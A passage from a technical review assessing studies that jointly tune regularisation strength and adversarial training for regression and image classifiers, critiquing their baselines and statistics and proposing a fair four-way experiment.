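On the other three datasets, the noise adds only 0.002 to 0.003 to either model's error, so almost all of the improvement there must come from better predictions on unaltered data. Training against perturbations probably helped the model generalise from 40 rows, as extra regularisation might have done.

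The stopping rule makes the gains harder to trust. After 1,000 weight updates, Sato and colleagues stopped as soon as an update of λ failed to improve the test error. They therefore used the test data to help choose the models, although 100 validation rows were available for this. Both models had the same advantage, but it may not have helped them equally. The reported spread also covers only variation from the noise, not from the choice of the 40 training rows, which could easily matter more.

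The two models also train for different numbers of steps. The two-level model takes 30 steps on the weights for each value of λ. The three-level model takes 30 attack steps, with three steps on the weights after each one. If the weights restart from the same point every time, as in the printed algorithm, the three-level model's final weights are only three steps from their starting values. Weights that start small would then stay small, which alone would make the model less sensitive to noise.

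### Removing one level at a time

*A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* has a more informative design because it removes the tuner and the attacker one at a time. It also uses larger datasets (1,599 red wines, 4,898 white wines and 20,640 rows of California housing data) and trains on 70% of each. It averages the test error over ten training runs, each tested with 100 draws of noise.

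On both wine datasets, tuning λ without an attacker worked better than training against an attacker without tuning, but the reverse was true on the housing data. The full three-level version was the most consistent across the datasets, although the two-level versions had competitive running times. The paper also tried the order of levels that Sato and colleagues used, with the learner innermost, which gave a similar or higher test error on red wine.

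The results suggest that tuning and adversarial training can each help, and that which helps more depends on the data. However, the paper does not state which λ the untuned version used, and if that value was poor, almost any tuning would have helped.

The noise test also favours models with small weights, regardless of why the weights are small. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, so it adds 25‖w‖² to the expected error. For a model with eleven weights of 0.1, the extra error would be 2.75, and halving every weight would cut it to 0.69. A stronger penalty could shrink the weights this much without any attacker. A model tuned without an attacker, but with noise added to the validation data, would have been a useful comparison.

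It is also unclear how much tuning took place on the housing data. The three-level version updated the logarithm of the regularisation strength with a step size of 0.01/i at update i. If the derivative were 1 at every update, 100 updates would change the strength by only about 5%. The version without an attacker used steps ten times larger, which would change it by 68%. The derivatives may have been much larger than 1, but the paper does not report the selected strengths, which would settle this.

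Neither regression study tested the model against a worst-case perturbation of the test data. Random noise is a much easier test, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed on MNIST. The 2025 paper predicts similar performance on image classification but includes no image experiments.

### Images: tuning added little until the attacker arrived

Jiao and colleagues tested DTZO on four image datasets against two other distributed methods that use only function values. FedZOO fits the weights to clean images without a penalty. FedRZO also tunes λ, but has no attacker. The score is the average of clean accuracy and robustness to PGD-7 with a budget of 0.05. The table shows the mean score over five runs.

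| Dataset | FedZOO: no penalty, no attacker | FedRZO: λ tuned, no attacker | DTZO: λ tuned, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 52.89% | 54.05% | 79.27% |
| QMNIST | 52.45% | 54.67% | 78.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 48.74% | 50.23% | 70.07% |
| USPS | 72.77% | 73.79% | 85.13% |

Switching from FedZOO to FedRZO added 1.0 to 2.2 points, and switching from FedRZO to DTZO, which adds the attacker, added another 11.3 to 25.2. The standard deviations are all below 0.9 points, so the large gaps are not due to chance.

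The second gain is expected, because robustness makes up half of the score and the networks without an attacker were never trained on attacked images. Jiao and colleagues attribute DTZO's lead to its ability to handle more levels. But adversarial training with a fixed λ might have reached the same score, and the comparison did not include it. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that DTZO can train a more robust network without gradients, but almost no evidence that tuning λ at the same time helps.

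The average also doesn't show the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. If robustness here means accuracy under attack, it cannot exceed clean accuracy. DTZO's 79.27% on MNIST could be anything from 79.27% on both measures to 100% clean and 58.54% robust, and FedRZO's 54.05% anything from 54.05% on both to 100% clean and 8.10% robust. Clean accuracy could therefore have been more than 20 points lower with the attacker present, or more than 45 points higher. The December 2024 version of the paper gives accuracy only as this average.

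Both DTZO scores are low compared with those of networks trained with gradients. The certified results given earlier imply that AD-CERT must average at least 98.9% on MNIST under any attack with a budget of 0.05. On Fashion-MNIST, the network of distance-based neurons must average at least 82.7%, compared with 70.07% for DTZO.

The comparison is unfair because DTZO has to work without gradients and with data spread over several machines. The experiment is also of limited use to a developer who has gradients. A network that is still far from fitting its training data usually needs little regularisation, so the best λ for DTZO may be very different from the best λ for a well-trained network.

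In one of the smaller experiments, on USPS, DTZO scored higher when it kept adding cuts for more iterations, and its test loss was lower on both clean and attacked images. Enforcing the lower levels of the nested problem more tightly seems to help, which fits the earlier concern about loose cuts. The experiment tightens both lower levels together, so it does not separate the effect of the attack from that of the weight penalty.

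### Fine-tuning with a learned penalty

The November 2026 paper on FPLL contains two image experiments, and only the fine-tuning experiment learns a regularisation strength. The network starts from weights w_pre that it learned on one dataset, then trains on another under attack. The learner minimises the loss on attacked images plus

γ‖w − w_pre‖²

The tuner chooses γ by clean validation loss. The larger γ is, the closer the weights stay to their old values, w_pre, and the less they adapt to the new images. If w_pre were zero, this would be the usual squared-weight penalty with strength γ, so the experiment closely resembles the joint problem.

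Jiao and colleagues used a three-layer network, ten workers, and MNIST, USPS and Fashion-MNIST images at 16 × 16 pixels. They again attacked with PGD-7 at 0.05. The score averages clean accuracy on the old dataset, clean accuracy on the new one, and robust accuracy on the new one. FPLL did best in the four transfers between datasets that they plotted. In the transfer from USPS to MNIST, it also needed fewer rounds of communication than AFTO, the three-level method with linear cuts.

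This comparison is more careful than the one for DTZO. Jiao and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate separately, trying seven values on the same validation set, and gave all methods the same number of communication rounds. They also included ordinary fine-tuning with PGD-7, which has an attacker but does not learn γ.

That baseline is close to adversarial training with a fixed regularisation strength, but it also differs from FPLL in other ways. It runs on one machine instead of ten, and it apparently has no penalty to keep the weights near w_pre. Even without tuning, such a penalty would help preserve accuracy on the old dataset, which makes up a third of the score. PGD-7 fine-tuning with γ fixed at a few different values would show whether learning γ helps.

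The printed formula does not specify whether the validation images come from the old dataset, the new one or both. If they come only from the new one, tuning does not directly reward accuracy on the old one, and any benefit there would be a side effect. The learning rates, however, came from a search that rewarded accuracy on both datasets and robustness on the new one, so some of the balance between these aims may come from the learning rates and not from γ.

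### Continual learning and forgetting

The other FPLL experiment has larger and more precise gains, but it has no regularisation strength to tune. Jiao and colleagues split each dataset into two tasks of five consecutive classes, such as the digits 0–4 and 5–9, and train the network on the first task, then the second. The score is the average of clean and PGD-7 accuracy on each task.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
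|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 training | 60.51% | 51.04% |
| FedAvg with EWC | 67.18% | 50.87% |
| AFTO | 77.85% | 69.63% |
| FPLL with AFTO's linear cuts | 87.23% | 82.07% |
| FPLL | 92.97% | 86.44% |

Forgetting may account for much of FPLL's 32-point lead over PGD-7 training on MNIST. Networks that move on to a new task often lose what they learned on the previous one, and plain PGD training does nothing to prevent this. A network that was perfect on the new task, with and without an attack, but guessed among five labels on the old one would score (100 + 100 + 20 + 20)/4 = 60%, almost exactly what PGD-7 training scored. The PGD-7 network could therefore have been highly robust on the task it had just learned, but other combinations give the same average, so the score does not prove that it forgot the first task.

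FPLL clearly did not forget the first task on MNIST. Its four figures average 92.97%, so none can be below about 72%, even if the other three are 100%. FPLL's formulation helps by giving the old task its own optimisation problem and weights, and giving the new task additional weights.

EWC (elastic weight consolidation), a standard defence against forgetting, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. It scored nearly seven points higher than PGD-7 training on MNIST but slightly lower on Fashion-MNIST. As described, the EWC baseline protects against forgetting but does not train on attacked images, whereas PGD-7 training does the reverse. Combining the two would have made a much stronger baseline.

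The table also shows part of the reason for FPLL's 15.1-point lead over AFTO on MNIST. Replacing the linear cuts in FPLL with curved ones accounts for 5.7 points. The other 9.4 come from the remaining differences, including the number of levels and how FPLL combines the workers' conflicting objectives. These findings are useful for understanding algorithms for nested problems, but they do not help determine whether λ should be tuned jointly with adversarial training.

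### Retuning λ when the training data are poisoned

The best evidence that the right λ for image classifiers changes under attack comes from data poisoning. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, whose datasets include MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, reported that relearning λ gives substantial protection.

In the one-weight model, for example, the poisoner described earlier changes x from 1 to 0.9. Without a penalty, this raises the fitted weight from 1 to about 1.111 and the clean loss to 0.0062. A developer who has a trusted example with x = 1 and y = 1 can add the penalty (λ/2)w² and retune λ on that example. The poisoned fit is then w = 0.9/(0.81 + λ), so λ = 0.09 returns the weight to 1 and removes the damage.

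Keeping λ = 0.09 after the poisoning stops would hurt performance, because training on clean data would give w ≈ 0.917 and a loss of about 0.0034, so the developer has to relearn λ for the current data.

Retuning is only a partial defence, even in this small model. A poisoner who expects it can change x to 1.1 instead, which lowers the fitted weight to about 0.909. A penalty can only lower the weight further, so the developer's best option is to keep λ = 0, which leaves a clean loss of 0.0041. That is still a third less than the 0.0062 the poisoner could cause if the developer never retuned.

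None of this protects against changes to the test images. After the developer restores w = 1, an attacker who alters x by 0.1 at test time still causes a loss of 0.005, the same as before the poisoning. The poisoning results therefore support the idea that λ should depend on the attack, but we can't use their size to estimate the gain from tuning λ for adversarial training.

### The missing two-by-two comparison

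Testing whether joint tuning helps requires four kinds of network, one for each combination of fixed or tuned λ and training with or without the attacker. The table shows which of these each study included. For FPLL, the table covers only fine-tuning, where γ replaces λ.

| Study | Fixed, no attacker | Tuned, no attacker | Fixed, with attacker | Tuned, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, regression | no | yes | no | yes, poisoning |
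| TSG, regression | no | yes | yes, value not stated | yes |
| DTZO, images | yes, no penalty | yes | no | yes |
| FPLL, images | unclear | unclear | roughly, PGD-7 fine-tuning | yes |

The most important comparison is between the last two columns, and no image study makes it under equal conditions. A suitable experiment on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST could work as follows:

1. Hold back 10,000 of the 60,000 training images for validation, and leave the test images alone until the end.
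2. Choose the fixed λ in advance, for example a common default for weight decay.
3. For the tuned network with an attacker, run PGD-7 training at each of ten values of λ and keep the network that does best on the validation images.
4. For the fixed network with an attacker, run PGD-7 training ten times at the default λ with different random seeds, and keep the best in the same way.
5. Do the same without an attacker, but train 80 networks for each case instead of ten, to use the same amount of computation.
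6. Repeat everything three times with new seeds and new splits.
7. Measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy separately, using AutoAttack and a longer gradient-free attack at 0.3 for MNIST or 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST.

Without step 4, the comparison would favour joint tuning because it gets more attempts, and the best of ten networks usually looks better than a single one.

Each of the four cases takes as much computation as the 20-hour search budgeted earlier, so one dataset takes 80 hours on one machine, plus the time for the validation and test attacks. Both datasets would take about a week. Three repetitions should be enough to detect a gap of about half a point between the fixed and tuned networks, but MNIST may need ten or more because many of its differences are smaller.

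The experimenter should select the adversarially trained networks twice, once by clean validation loss, as in the published versions of the joint problem, and once by robust validation accuracy. This requires no extra training. If the two criteria choose different values of λ, the experiment will also show how much robustness is lost by selecting on clean loss.

The networks trained without an attacker will have almost no robust accuracy at these budgets, whatever their λ. They are mainly useful for finding the λ that ordinary tuning would select. If both searches use the same ten values, the experimenter will already have an adversarially trained network at that λ. If that network does as well as the one tuned with the attacker present, developers could tune λ with ordinary training, at an eighth of the computation, and add the attacker afterwards. If it does clearly worse, the result would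 support joint tuning.

None of the four studies compares its three-level algorithm with a plain grid search over λ, so they don't establish whether such an algorithm is the best way to tune λ. An experimenter could make the comparison by giving the algorithm the same computation as a grid search over ten values, then retraining the network with PGD-7 at the λ it selects. The algorithm's budget should include this retraining.
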